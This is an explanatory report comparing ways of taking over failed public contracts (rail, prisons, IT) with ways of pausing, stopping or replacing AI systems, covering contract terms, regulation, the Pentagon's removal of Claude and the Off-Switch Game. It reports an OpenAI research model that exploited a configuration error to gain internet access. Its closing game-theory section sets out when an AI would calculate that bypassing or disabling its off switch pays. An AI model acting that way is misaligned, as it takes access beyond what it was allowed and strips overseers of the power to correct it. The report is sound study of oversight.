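The Physical Laboratory fits this explanation well. Laser paid its builder for progress rather than for laboratories that met the specification. By autumn 2001 it had paid £76 million of the £82 million price, although only nine of the 16 modules were finished and the rest would cost at least another £45 million. The builder had only £6 million left to earn, so it had little reason to continue. The department's main obstacles to termination were legal, and it could manage the repairs once the contract ended.

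Lack of money also explains much of what happened at the Royal Liverpool. Carillion expected to lose £83 million on the hospital, according to the National Audit Office (2018), and the project company had almost no reserves to cover the cost after Carillion failed. The contract made this worse by requiring compensation before anyone properly knew what the hospital would cost to finish. No hospital trust could be expected to employ its own builders in case a contractor went bankrupt. But the £42 million payment resulted from a lack of information, and an earlier independent survey of the structure might have prevented it.

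In 2016, Maryland signed a partnership with a private company for the Purple Line, a 16-mile light-rail line in the suburbs of Washington, DC. The company's builder left in 2020 after a long dispute over who should pay for delays. The Maryland Transit Administration kept some of the work going by taking over many of the subcontracts, but it had no replacement for the main builder. Late that year the state agreed to pay $250 million to settle the dispute, and its private partner stayed on to find another builder.

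The state approved the new construction contract in January 2022 for $3.4 billion, and the total cost of the partnership rose from $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. Full construction resumed that summer, in the year the line had been due to open. The original failure was largely about the contract and money, since a better agreement about delays might have kept the first builder. But the state could take over the paperwork and the smaller suppliers much more easily than the construction itself, which left it with a half-built railway for nearly two years.

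The Post Office case fits the explanation least well. The Post Office had the right to end the data-centre services, and Fujitsu was asking it to plan for Fujitsu's departure. Extra money and better management of New Branch IT would probably have helped. But even after setting aside £492 million for new suppliers, the Post Office could not have replaced Fujitsu by March 2026, because a new operator first had to learn how Horizon worked.

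## What makes a takeover possible: standby operators, exit plans and tests

The Post Office had a right to leave Fujitsu but had nobody ready to run Horizon. By contrast, when the Ministry of Justice stepped in at Birmingham prison in August 2018, it could send a governor and officers from its own service, because the state already ran most prisons in England and Wales.

Two weeks later the prisons minister, Rory Stewart, told MPs that Paul Newton, a highly experienced public-sector governor, had taken charge. He said the ministry had also brought in 32 experienced staff and cut the number of prisoners by 300 (UK Parliament, *Shadow Justice Secretary asks about HMP Birmingham*, 2018).

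The 32 newcomers joined G4S's officers instead of replacing them, so the state needed only new managers and some reinforcements. The Ministry of Justice also made the job smaller by removing 300 prisoners, which it could do because it had other prisons. A customer with only one prison would have had no governor to send and nowhere to put the prisoners. According to the ministry, G4S accepted that it could not make enough progress without help, which probably avoided an argument over whether the ministry could step in.

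The ministry originally meant to return the prison to G4S once conditions improved, as Civil Service World's *G4S loses Birmingham prison contract as MoJ retains control* reports. In February 2019 the ministry extended the step-in to the end of the summer. On 1 April it announced that it would keep the prison and end the contract seven years early. G4S paid £9.9 million to cover both the extra cost of the step-in and some essential maintenance, so the cost of the takeover alone is unclear. Newton stayed on, and G4S's staff were to move to public contracts in July.

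Stewart explained that the prison needed "stability and continuity". He denied any change of policy on private prisons and praised two others that G4S was running, according to the UK government. But returning Birmingham would have meant another change of management at a prison that had only just begun to recover. The prison service already ran most of the country's prisons, which had made it able to take over Birmingham and also made it less necessary to give the prison back, since keeping one more was easy.

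Serco had run Lowdham Grange, a prison near Nottingham, for 25 years before Sodexo won the contract and took over in February 2023. Both companies knew how to run prisons and the handover was planned, but HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Transition between providers causing turbulence at HMP Lowdham Grange* (2023) reports that the change unsettled the prison. According to the independent board that monitors Lowdham Grange, the prison had four private directors within a year before a state governor took over on 18 December 2023 (Lowdham Grange IMB, 2024).

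The prison service sent up to 50 experienced officers and managers, and Sodexo sent more from its other prisons. Violence towards staff fell by half, according to the UK government's *HMP Lowdham Grange contract to transition to public sector control*. In May 2024 the two sides agreed in principle that the state would keep this prison too. Sodexo would pay for the step-in and for additional running costs up to February 2028, the earliest date the state could have used a break clause in the contract.

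### A standby operator for the railways

The prison service could step in because it already ran prisons. The Department for Transport did not run trains in 2009, so it had to create an organisation that could. From the mid-1990s, private companies ran most British passenger trains under franchises, contracts that typically lasted seven to ten years. The Railways Act 1993 required the transport secretary to keep services going if a franchise failed. When the owner of the East Coast operator got into financial trouble in 2006, the department kept the operator on under a management contract until it found a replacement.

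The replacement, National Express, promised the government £1.4 billion over seven and a half years to run trains between London and Scotland, but a recession followed. According to the National Audit Office's *The InterCity East Coast Passenger Rail Franchise* (2011), the department received the company's accounts every month, began raising concerns in June 2008 and rated the franchise as high risk by January 2009. On 1 July 2009 National Express announced that it would put in no more money than it had already promised.

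The department considered paying National Express to keep running the trains, but the fees would have come to about £12 million and looked like a reward for failure. A competition for a temporary operator would have taken at least four months, and it could not start until National Express defaulted or agreed to it. The department instead set up a public company, Directly Operated Railways, using off-the-shelf shell companies. The department had written guidance for doing this, but it contained little detail on the new company's governance. The department decided to staff the company with experienced train-operator managers rather than civil servants.

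National Express ran the trains until the handover on 13 November 2009, and services continued without a break. Its cooperation mattered because the department needed five months from the start of its contingency planning to take over. If National Express had stopped work in July, the department would have had a legal duty to run trains but no company ready to run them.

The department later took over four more franchises in this way:

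| Takeover | Service | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | East Coast | National Express stopped funding losses | Private again from March 2015 |
| June 2018 | East Coast | Virgin Trains East Coast could not afford its promised payments | Still public |
| March 2020 | Northern | Poor performance | Still public |
| October 2021 | Southeastern | Serious breach of the franchise agreement | Still public |
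| May 2023 | TransPennine Express | Poor service, including cancellations | Still public |

In a takeover of this kind, most of the train company moves to the new operator. The Department for Transport's *Short-term Intercity East Coast train operator 2018 options report* (2018) describes a business with 3,200 employees, 11 stations and four depots. Its employees, leases on trains and buildings, and supply contracts would all pass to the public operator. Network Rail owned the track and signals throughout, and the department already set the basic timetable. The new operator mainly had to supply directors, a legal entity, IT systems and a brand.

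Virgin Trains East Coast had been able to borrow resources from its owners' other railway businesses during strikes, but a public operator would lose that help. The department also expected passengers to need time to get used to a new brand.

The 2009 takeover did not guarantee better service. The share of East Coast trains arriving within ten minutes of schedule fell from 89% at the handover to 83.7% by early 2011. Problems with track and signals caused most of the delays, but delays attributable to the operator also rose, from 4.2 to 6.8 minutes per 1,000 miles. That rate was still good for a long-distance operator, and the National Audit Office could not tell whether the change of operator was to blame for the increase.

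#### Why the standby helped in negotiations

The public operator also let the department refuse a bad deal. National Express had offered £150 million to leave the East Coast franchise by agreement and keep its two others. The department estimated that it would have received £121 million of that anyway after a default, so the offer added only £29 million. Five of the other 15 franchisees were at high risk of failing and were watching how the department responded.

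The National Audit Office estimated that if three of the other train operators had left on terms similar to National Express's, they would have paid £60 million and left taxpayers with losses of £140 million to £280 million. None of them asked to leave. They may have stayed mainly to protect their reputations, so the estimate doesn't measure what the standby operator saved. But the department would have found it much harder to turn National Express down if nobody else could have run the trains.

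In 2018 the UK Department for Transport thought its choice of operator for the East Coast rail line would have only a moderate influence on other companies, because Stagecoach and Virgin had already lost £186 million on the franchise.

### Scaling the standby down and up again

Ministers returned the East Coast to private hands in March 2015, more than two years later than the department had planned in 2011, and then wound down Directly Operated Railways. The rail minister Claire Perry said that keeping its full structure on a "just in case" basis was a poor use of taxpayers' money. In its place, a small team inside the department monitored the franchises, and three firms, Arup, SNC-Lavalin and EY, agreed to help if a franchise failed. According to Perry (2016), in *Railways*, their fees were capped at £616,000 for two years, with extra daily rates if the firms had to get a train operator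 running.

The opposition's transport spokeswoman, Lilian Greenwood, objected that ministers were weakening their own bargaining position. The Independent's *Government accused of 'contracting out' emergency train franchises to private firms* adds that, besides waiting for failures, the old company had prepared plans for other franchises and drawn up a comparison bid when only one private company competed. Greenwood also thought that advisers with rail experience would have conflicts of interest, because they would be bidding for other work.

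The smaller arrangement worked the first time it was tested. The department notified Virgin Trains East Coast of a default in January 2018 and took over that June. It had prepared the public operator while negotiating a short new contract with Virgin, so that both options would be available. It considered bringing in a different private company, but had too little time to run a fair competition and let a newcomer examine the business.

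The choice between the public operator and Virgin was close. Virgin could have earned about £21 million for good performance, while the public operator would have cost £8 million more in transition work. On those figures, choosing the public operator left taxpayers £13 million better off. But the new brand might have cost £32 million in lost revenue, which would have made Virgin £19 million cheaper.

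These sums exclude the cost of keeping the public operator ready. That was correct for a decision in 2018, since the money was already spent, but it means the sums cannot be used to judge whether keeping the operator ready was worth the cost. They may also understate the value of having it ready, because Virgin might have asked for more than £21 million if the department had had no alternative.

#### Could it take over several operators at once?

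By 2022 the standby operator, now called DfT OLR Holdings, owned three train companies, which employed over 14,800 people and ran about a quarter of England's railway. It had only nine central staff. According to DOHL (2023), each takeover had taken three to four months to prepare, and the department typically considered two or three more operators possible candidates for takeover within a year.

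In December 2022 Ben Bradshaw MP asked a parliamentary committee's witnesses why the government did not repeat its East Coast rail takeover. Jennifer Williams, a journalist, replied that people in the industry had told her the standby operator could run only so many services. Gisby (2022) disagreed in *Email from the Chief Executive, DfT OLR Holdings Ltd*, promising the committee that the operator was ready however many franchises were in trouble and citing its three successful takeovers as evidence.

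Those takeovers were at least 19 months apart, so they are good evidence that nine people could handle one failure at a time, but little evidence that they could handle two or three in the same season. A recession can endanger several operators at once, as happened in 2009. Williams was repeating what others had told her, and Gisby was defending his own organisation, so the exchange did not settle the matter.

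Later events have not settled the question either. After Labour won the 2024 election, Parliament passed the *Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024*, which replaces franchises with public companies. The renamed DfT Operator took over four train companies between May 2025 and February 2026. Two more had followed by September 2026, bringing the total to ten, with Great Western due on 13 December and Avanti West Coast in March 2027, according to Full Fact's *Has the government brought the railways into public ownership?* (2026).

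That is a much faster pace, but the government chose the dates in advance and expanded the organisation to match. DfT Operator's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) reports that its workforce grew from 62 to over 300, including 182 civil servants who moved from the department on one day. A small standby organisation can therefore grow quickly if it has enough notice, which it would not have in an unexpected wave of failures.

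Handing services back has proved harder than taking them over. In its 2022 plan, the standby operator still aimed to return its train companies to the private sector. When it took on TransPennine, Railway Technology reported that ministers hoped the arrangement would be temporary. No service has gone back since 2015. In 2027 DfT Operator is due to merge into a new public body, Great British Railways, which will run the trains permanently.

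### What readiness cost

No published figure covers the whole cost of keeping the rail standby ready. The available figures mix the cost of waiting with the cost of taking over:

| Period | What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| 2009 | Ending the National Express franchise and starting its replacement | £5.6m |
| 2015–2017 | Three firms on standby | Up to £0.6m |
| 2018 | Extra transition work on the East Coast | £8m |
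| 2023–2026 | Seven firms to help maintain the standby and carry out takeovers | £20m |
| 2025 estimate | Preparation and checks for each planned transfer | £1m–£1.5m |

The cheapest arrangement cost about £300,000 a year for all the department's franchises, partly because it left most of the work until a franchise failed. The extra transition work in 2018 cost £8 million, which was small beside the expected East Coast revenue of roughly £2 billion over the temporary operator's term. When National Express failed, it forfeited a £31 million bond, which was more than the £15 million the department expected to spend on the takeover and on finding the next private operator.

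The later figures are harder to interpret. Some of the £20 million contract in the Department for Transport's *THRE0001 Operator of Last Resort Technical and Commercial Advisors* (2023) may have gone on the planned transfers that began in 2025. DfT Operator's payroll costs rose by £7.65 million between January 2024 and February 2026, according to Mather's *Department for Transport* (2026). By then it was preparing to run most of the railway, so most of that increase was not the cost of keeping an operator on standby.

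### What the paper safeguards supply

Few customers have a standby operator. Most rely on promises in the contract that are meant to make the operation easier to transfer. The UK government's Model Services Contract has a separate schedule on exit, *Schedule 21 (Exit Management)* (2025).

The schedule addresses the lack of information that troubled many PFI authorities. From the start of the contract, the supplier must keep a register of its assets, with their condition, location and value, and a list of the subcontracts and software licences that the service needs. It must also maintain a database that describes its technical systems and operating procedures in enough detail for another supplier to understand them. A customer considering a change of supplier can get this information on request and pass it to rival bidders, except for the supplier's prices and costs.

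The supplier must also write an exit plan within three months of the start and review it every year. If the supplier shows signs of financial distress, the customer can demand an update within 14 days. The plan needs separate arrangements for an "ordinary exit", which happens at the end of the term or with at least six months' notice, and an "emergency exit", which happens with less notice. The emergency arrangements must assume that the supplier may be unable to help fully.

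Suppose the government department from the earlier example gives its payroll supplier nine months' notice on 1 January. By the end of January, the supplier must produce a final exit plan that the department could carry out immediately. The department has until 1 February to ask for help with the transition. That help can continue for up to 24 months after the contract ends, or 30 if the department asks for an extension. Meanwhile, the supplier must keep the payroll up to standard, and it cannot sell equipment or change important subcontracts without permission. For up to a year after the contract ends, the new team can question the people who ran the payroll, if the supplier still employs them.

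If the supplier goes bankrupt on 1 January instead, the department may have little more than the register, the database and the emergency plan. A company that has stopped paying its employees is unlikely to provide the 24 months of help it promised. The supplier may also have overstated the quality of its documentation in the exit plan, and a customer with no payroll experts would struggle to notice the gaps.

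#### People, software and insolvency

Staff who transfer bring knowledge that the documents leave out. Under British regulations known as TUPE, employees who work mainly on a service can move with it to a new employer and keep their employment terms. These transfers let the rail and prison takeovers succeed with so few newcomers. Transfer works less well for shared services. A programmer who spends one day a week on each of five customers' payrolls will probably stay with the supplier, and the other four customers would object if that programmer left.

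Software escrow protects a customer that depends on a supplier's program. An independent company holds a copy of the source code, the human-readable version that programmers edit, and gives it to the customer if the supplier fails or stops supporting the program. The customer can then keep the software running and hire someone to repair it. But that person still has to understand the code, and for a system as tangled as Horizon, the code alone would not have produced a working service.

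The UK government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) advises buyers to consider planning for a supplier's collapse ("resolution planning") when a service is critical or when the supplier depends heavily on public-sector work. One such supplier's insolvency could interrupt many public services at once, as Carillion's did. A resolution plan identifies which services must continue and who could take them over, but it cannot guarantee that any contractor will accept the risk. After Carillion collapsed, the hospital trusts struggled to find contractors that would.

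### Financial regulators ask for tests

Banks and insurers outsource work that millions of customers rely on, and their regulators require tested exit plans. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. They must be able to leave a provider without harming the continuity or quality of service to clients. According to Unified Compliance, which compiles regulatory requirements, the plans must be documented, regularly reviewed and "sufficiently tested".

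The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, has had outsourcing rules in force since 31 March 2022, according to UK Finance's *PRA Outsourcing and TPRM Supervisory Statement*. The PRA distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed exit", which follows a provider's failure or insolvency. In *SS2/21*, it tells firms to start planning for a stressed exit before they sign an important outsourcing contract. They can then look for alternative providers, estimate the cost and time of leaving, and decide which signs of trouble would make them leave.

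The timing is the most useful part of this advice, because a bank that discovers before signing that nobody else can provide a service can still negotiate better terms, split the work between providers or keep it in-house. The National Physical Laboratory's owners had doubts before they signed, but afterwards they could do little about them without taking responsibility for the design.

The PRA also tells firms to define a successful exit using measurable criteria, such as cost and time, and to test their plans as soon as they can. Firms can choose the kind of test. A bank that keeps its own backup of data held by a cloud provider might check that the two copies match, while one that runs part of its system on its own machines might check whether those machines could take over from the provider. Firms also have to manage the risks of testing, such as data theft.

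For banks that need temporary help after a stressed exit, the PRA suggests escrow or a contractual right to keep using the technology for a while. *UK PRA publishes rules for outsourcing and third-party risk management* notes that the PRA does not require escrow.

#### Do the plans work?

There is little evidence on whether these plans work. In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for the failure of companies that administered their policies, and published a list of good practices, such as naming the people responsible, checking how long a replacement would take and testing key assumptions. Some insurers planned to act together if a provider they shared failed, and some recognised that stepping in would be hard if the provider served several customers from one system. But the PRA did not publish how many insurers did these things, or whether any plan had passed a test.

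A list of good practices is also a poor guide to what the typical insurer does. The PRA suggested that insurers planning to bring work back in-house consider where they would put hundreds of new staff, which is harder to arrange than a list of named contacts.

Tests vary in what they can reveal. A meeting where managers talk through a failure may expose an out-of-date phone number. Restoring a backup checks that the data is usable. Only running the service for a time without the operator shows whether the remaining staff can do the work, and a firm may reasonably hesitate to try this on its customers. The Post Office's attempt to leave Fujitsu's data centres was an unintended test of this kind. It exposed a lack of know-how that had apparently not stopped the plan from going ahead.

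The rail takeovers are therefore the best evidence available. They involved real failures, not exercises. In 2009 the rail department's officials and consultants kept journals of what they did, and the department used these to revise its guidance. But the department also had early warning and an outgoing operator that kept working, so its success does not show that a written plan would be enough for a bank whose provider suddenly stopped operating.

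### When readiness is worth paying for

An obvious objection to all this is that customers outsource to save money, and paying for a second team would cancel the savings. Suppose outsourcing a service saves a customer £5 million a year, and there is a 5% chance each year that the supplier fails. A failure would cost £30 million if the customer was unprepared and £10 million if it was ready. On average, readiness is then worth:

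5% × (£30m − £10m) = £1 million a year

A complete shadow workforce at £6 million a year would cost more than the customer saves by outsourcing, so the customer would do better to run the service itself. A small standby team at £800,000 would be worth having if it achieved the full £20 million reduction. An exit plan with annual tests at £200,000 would be worth having if it achieved even a quarter of that reduction.

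The objection is right about the shadow workforce, but the prison service and the railways kept only a small group of people who could manage someone else's staff. This works only if most of the staff, equipment and contracts can be separated from the failed operator. If the people with the essential knowledge will stay with the operator, a few new managers could do little.

The calculation also leaves out bargaining power. A supplier that knows the customer cannot leave can raise its price every year, including the 95% of years when it would not fail. A standby team that kept the supplier from charging an extra £500,000 would raise the value of readiness by half, even if the team never took over.

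Sharing can reduce the cost further. If ten similar customers split the £800,000 team, each would pay £80,000. If their suppliers failed independently, two or more would fail in the same year only about 9% of the time, so one team would usually be enough. In a recession, though, the failures would not be independent. A third of the other rail franchises were at high risk in 2009, so a team built for one failure could easily have faced several.

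On the railways, the government eventually went beyond keeping a standby operator and decided to take over all the remaining private operators. It expects to save between £110 million and £150 million a year in fees once it has done so, according to the Department for Transport's *Train Operating Companies* (2025). A public operator that ran trains less efficiently could lose that money elsewhere, but a customer that can already do the work has reason to question whether it should keep paying an operator's fees.

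The customers who would gain most from being ready for a takeover often find that readiness hardest to buy. Train companies' managers and drivers had skills that many other train companies could use, but Horizon is a one-off system. A customer with such a system has nobody to share a standby team with, so it would have to pay the whole cost of keeping a second group of people familiar with it.

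## How overriding an AI system resembles ending a contract, and how it differs

A company unhappy with an AI system has much the same choices as a customer unhappy with a contractor. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to settle motor claims, and the agent starts approving claims it should refuse. The insurer can pause the agent while investigating, switch it off for good, have its own staff settle the claims, or give the work to another model.

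| AI override | Contract counterpart | Who can usually order it | What the principal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop-work order | The user, for one task; the deploying organisation; the developer, if it hosts the model; the state, where the law allows | A way to manage without the work for a while |
| Shutdown | Termination | The deploying organisation; the developer, if it hosts the model; the state, where the law allows | Nothing more, if nobody relies on the work |
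| Human takeover | Step-in | The user, for one task; the deploying organisation | People who can do the work |
| Another model | New supplier | The deploying organisation | A tested alternative, with the data and instructions it needs |

A stop-work order is the mildest of the contract powers. The standard clause in US federal contracts lets the contracting officer halt some or all of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. Before the order expires, the officer must either cancel it or terminate the work. If the work resumes, the contractor can claim extra time and money for the interruption. A pause of an AI system has no such deadline unless the people who order it set one.

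The holders of these powers differ in how much they can stop. One of the insurer's employees may be able to stop a single claim, while the insurer can stop the agent throughout its business. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once, but will not know which customers could manage without it. If a customer runs its own copy, the developer may be unable to stop that copy.

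### What customers write into AI contracts

The insurer's contract may not give it the powers in the table. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that many companies still use AI agents under contracts written for ordinary software, which does little until a person uses it. Those contracts may give the customer no right to suspend or override an agent in real time, see its logs or get the supplier's help with an investigation, even though the customer must still justify the agent's decisions to regulators.

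Damages are a poor substitute for a right to stop the agent early, because suppliers typically offer software "as is", exclude many kinds of loss and cap their liability at the fees. If the insurer pays £100,000 a year and the agent wrongly pays out £2 million in claims, the insurer could recover at most £100,000.

Newer contracts can include what Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* calls "kill-switch" rights. These let the customer suspend an agent immediately if it behaves unpredictably or creates a compliance risk, even if the vendor disagrees, and leave any dispute for later. The British step-in clause is weaker, because a supplier can block a step-in by showing that the authority caused the problem.

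Morgan Lewis also describes terms that oblige a vendor to pause or retrain a model whose results have drifted, even though the system is still technically available. Another term requires the agent to run in "shadow mode", processing real cases without affecting live decisions, until someone has validated its performance. The insurer could test a possible replacement the same way, by running it on a month of claims and comparing its results with the current model's. Few customers could afford to hire a second contractor just to repeat the first one's work.

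Some companies hire an integrator to build AI agents from several suppliers' products. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) advises these companies to settle who can suspend an agent, reduce its authority, require more human review or roll back to an earlier release. Otherwise the company, the integrator and the model's developer might each wait for another to act.

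The same guidance treats exit as a problem of know-how. The integrator may hold the prompts, configurations, test cases, monitoring rules and written procedures that the company needs to run its agents. Without clear terms, the company may find on leaving that neither it nor a new provider can run the agents. Mayer Brown recommends negotiating these terms at signing, while the company still has bargaining power, as the PRA advises banks to do.

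Much of this know-how is text, which an integrator can hand over more easily than Fujitsu could hand over its engineers' experience of Horizon. But instructions that work well with one model may work poorly with another, so a new supplier has to test the agents again. Because the agents' outputs vary, one successful test is weak evidence that they are reliable. An agent that mishandles 5% of claims would pass a single test 95% of the time, but would pass 50 in a row only about 8% of the time. Mayer Brown suggests judging agents on their results across an agreed set of cases.

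These are lawyers' recommendations, and they don't show how many customers get the terms. Clifford Chance acknowledges that a company buying an off-the-shelf tool may have no chance to negotiate.

### Rules on stopping and lock-in

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can disregard or reverse an output and can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters when an agent is interrupted during a task, because a half-finished transfer of customer records could be worse than a finished one.

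The requirement does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that manufacturers build into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not require organisations to keep people who can do the work once the system has stopped.

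American guidance for federal buyers deals more with replacement. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, which told agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one AI vendor. It recommends protections that include knowledge transfer and the ability to move data and models elsewhere. The memorandum exempts national security systems, where the government's hardest attempt to replace an AI supplier took place in 2026.

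### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

At the time, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites. In its November account, OpenAI dates the start of the pause five days earlier and gives a different cause. Outsiders therefore depended on OpenAI to learn when and why it had paused training.

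OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. In a British step-out, the authority judges whether the supplier is ready. OpenAI ordered the pause, fixed the problem and judged its own readiness to resume. That probably made the pause quicker, but gave outsiders less assurance that the fix was adequate.

Customers do not rely on models still in training, so this pause resembled the cancellation of the Crusader more than the takeover of a working prison. OpenAI lost time, and Condon reports that it was the company's second halt in three months. But the episode does not show that OpenAI could withdraw a model from millions of users without seriously harming its customers.

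OpenAI also has a system called Control Room, which it says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the company's most capable research models stops too. A contractor, by contrast, usually keeps working when its customer's contract manager is away.

### The order to remove Claude

The US government had a harder time when it tried to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, because people were relying on it. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

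Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not foreseen what AI would do to surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would cut it off as a risk to the military's supply chain, and warned that he might instead use the Defense Production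 Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months to remove Claude from military platforms (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, or by 2 September (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

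#### An easy exit that became a lawsuit

The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude without much legal difficulty. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but a customer does not need to prove poor performance to change suppliers, and the California court accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the military switch from Claude.

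The government went much further by also barring defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the supply-chain label and the president's order, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.

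In a separate case under a different law, on the security of federal purchasing, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. After the two rulings, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but Lin has held the broader penalties unlawful.

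The two courts took different views of the developer's power over its model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to prevent it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no access to the model once it was running in a national security system. Even if a developer cannot change a deployed copy, it may still decide how the next version behaves, so a customer that needs that version still depends on the developer.

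#### How hard Claude was to replace

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. An official had already conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other companies were behind in specialised government applications. The Pentagon could have had many possible suppliers but none ready to take over all of Claude's work.

Installing another model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on Claude takes much longer. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one contractor said the Pentagon might need months to recertify its systems. Some military users were delaying the change, and others planned to return to Claude once the dispute ended.

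Defence users gave the longest estimate in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*, three times the phase-out period. They expected to spend most of that time retraining tools, rebuilding connections and checking that dependent systems still worked. In the British rail takeovers, the directors changed but most of the employees and equipment stayed in place, whereas the Pentagon had to replace a component that other systems depended on.

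These estimates come largely from unnamed people who liked Claude and may have wanted to discourage its removal. But Huamani described the removal as still under way on 25 September, more than three weeks after the 180-day deadline. The litigation may have caused some of the delay, since users who expected Anthropic to win had little reason to hurry.

### When an AI system does better by deferring

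The Claude dispute was between a government and a company. Researchers have also studied whether an AI system itself would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Acting immediately stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.

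Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Stopping is worth nothing. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A perfect judge would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to that judge is worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot gains by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision carries information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either better or worse than stopping.

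Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human wrongly stops a share e of good actions and wrongly allows the same share of bad ones. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the robot expects the human to err more often than that, it would, by its own estimate, serve the human's interests better by bypassing the human.

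The limit becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the error rate is below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by asking a human first, and it loses if the human might refuse. If the robot's confidence is justified, bypassing the human may be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. But if the confidence comes from a mistake in the robot's design, the same calculation leads the robot to bypass the people who could correct it.

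A single error rate may be too harsh on people, who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a human who allows an action worth U with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human in the example wrongly stops about 12% of good actions but allows only about 2% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth about 7, compared with 6.6 if the human misjudged 12% of each kind.

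*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain will be too inefficient to be useful. For example, an insurer would soon stop using an agent that asked about every claim.

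#### When stopping is costly

The game so far treats stopping as free. That is reasonable for a model in training, but not for a system that people depend on. Suppose the insurer has no other way to settle claims, so that stopping the agent costs it 20. A perfect judge would then get:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Even with a perfect judge, this is no better than letting the agent act without asking, because stopping a bad action now does as much harm as allowing it. A judge who made any mistakes would make matters worse, because wrongly stopping a good action would also cause a loss of 20.

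A fallback reduces the cost of stopping and restores some of the veto's value. Acting without asking is worth 4 in every row:

| Cost of stopping | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the error rate is below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 7 | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 11% |
| 20 | 4 | Never |

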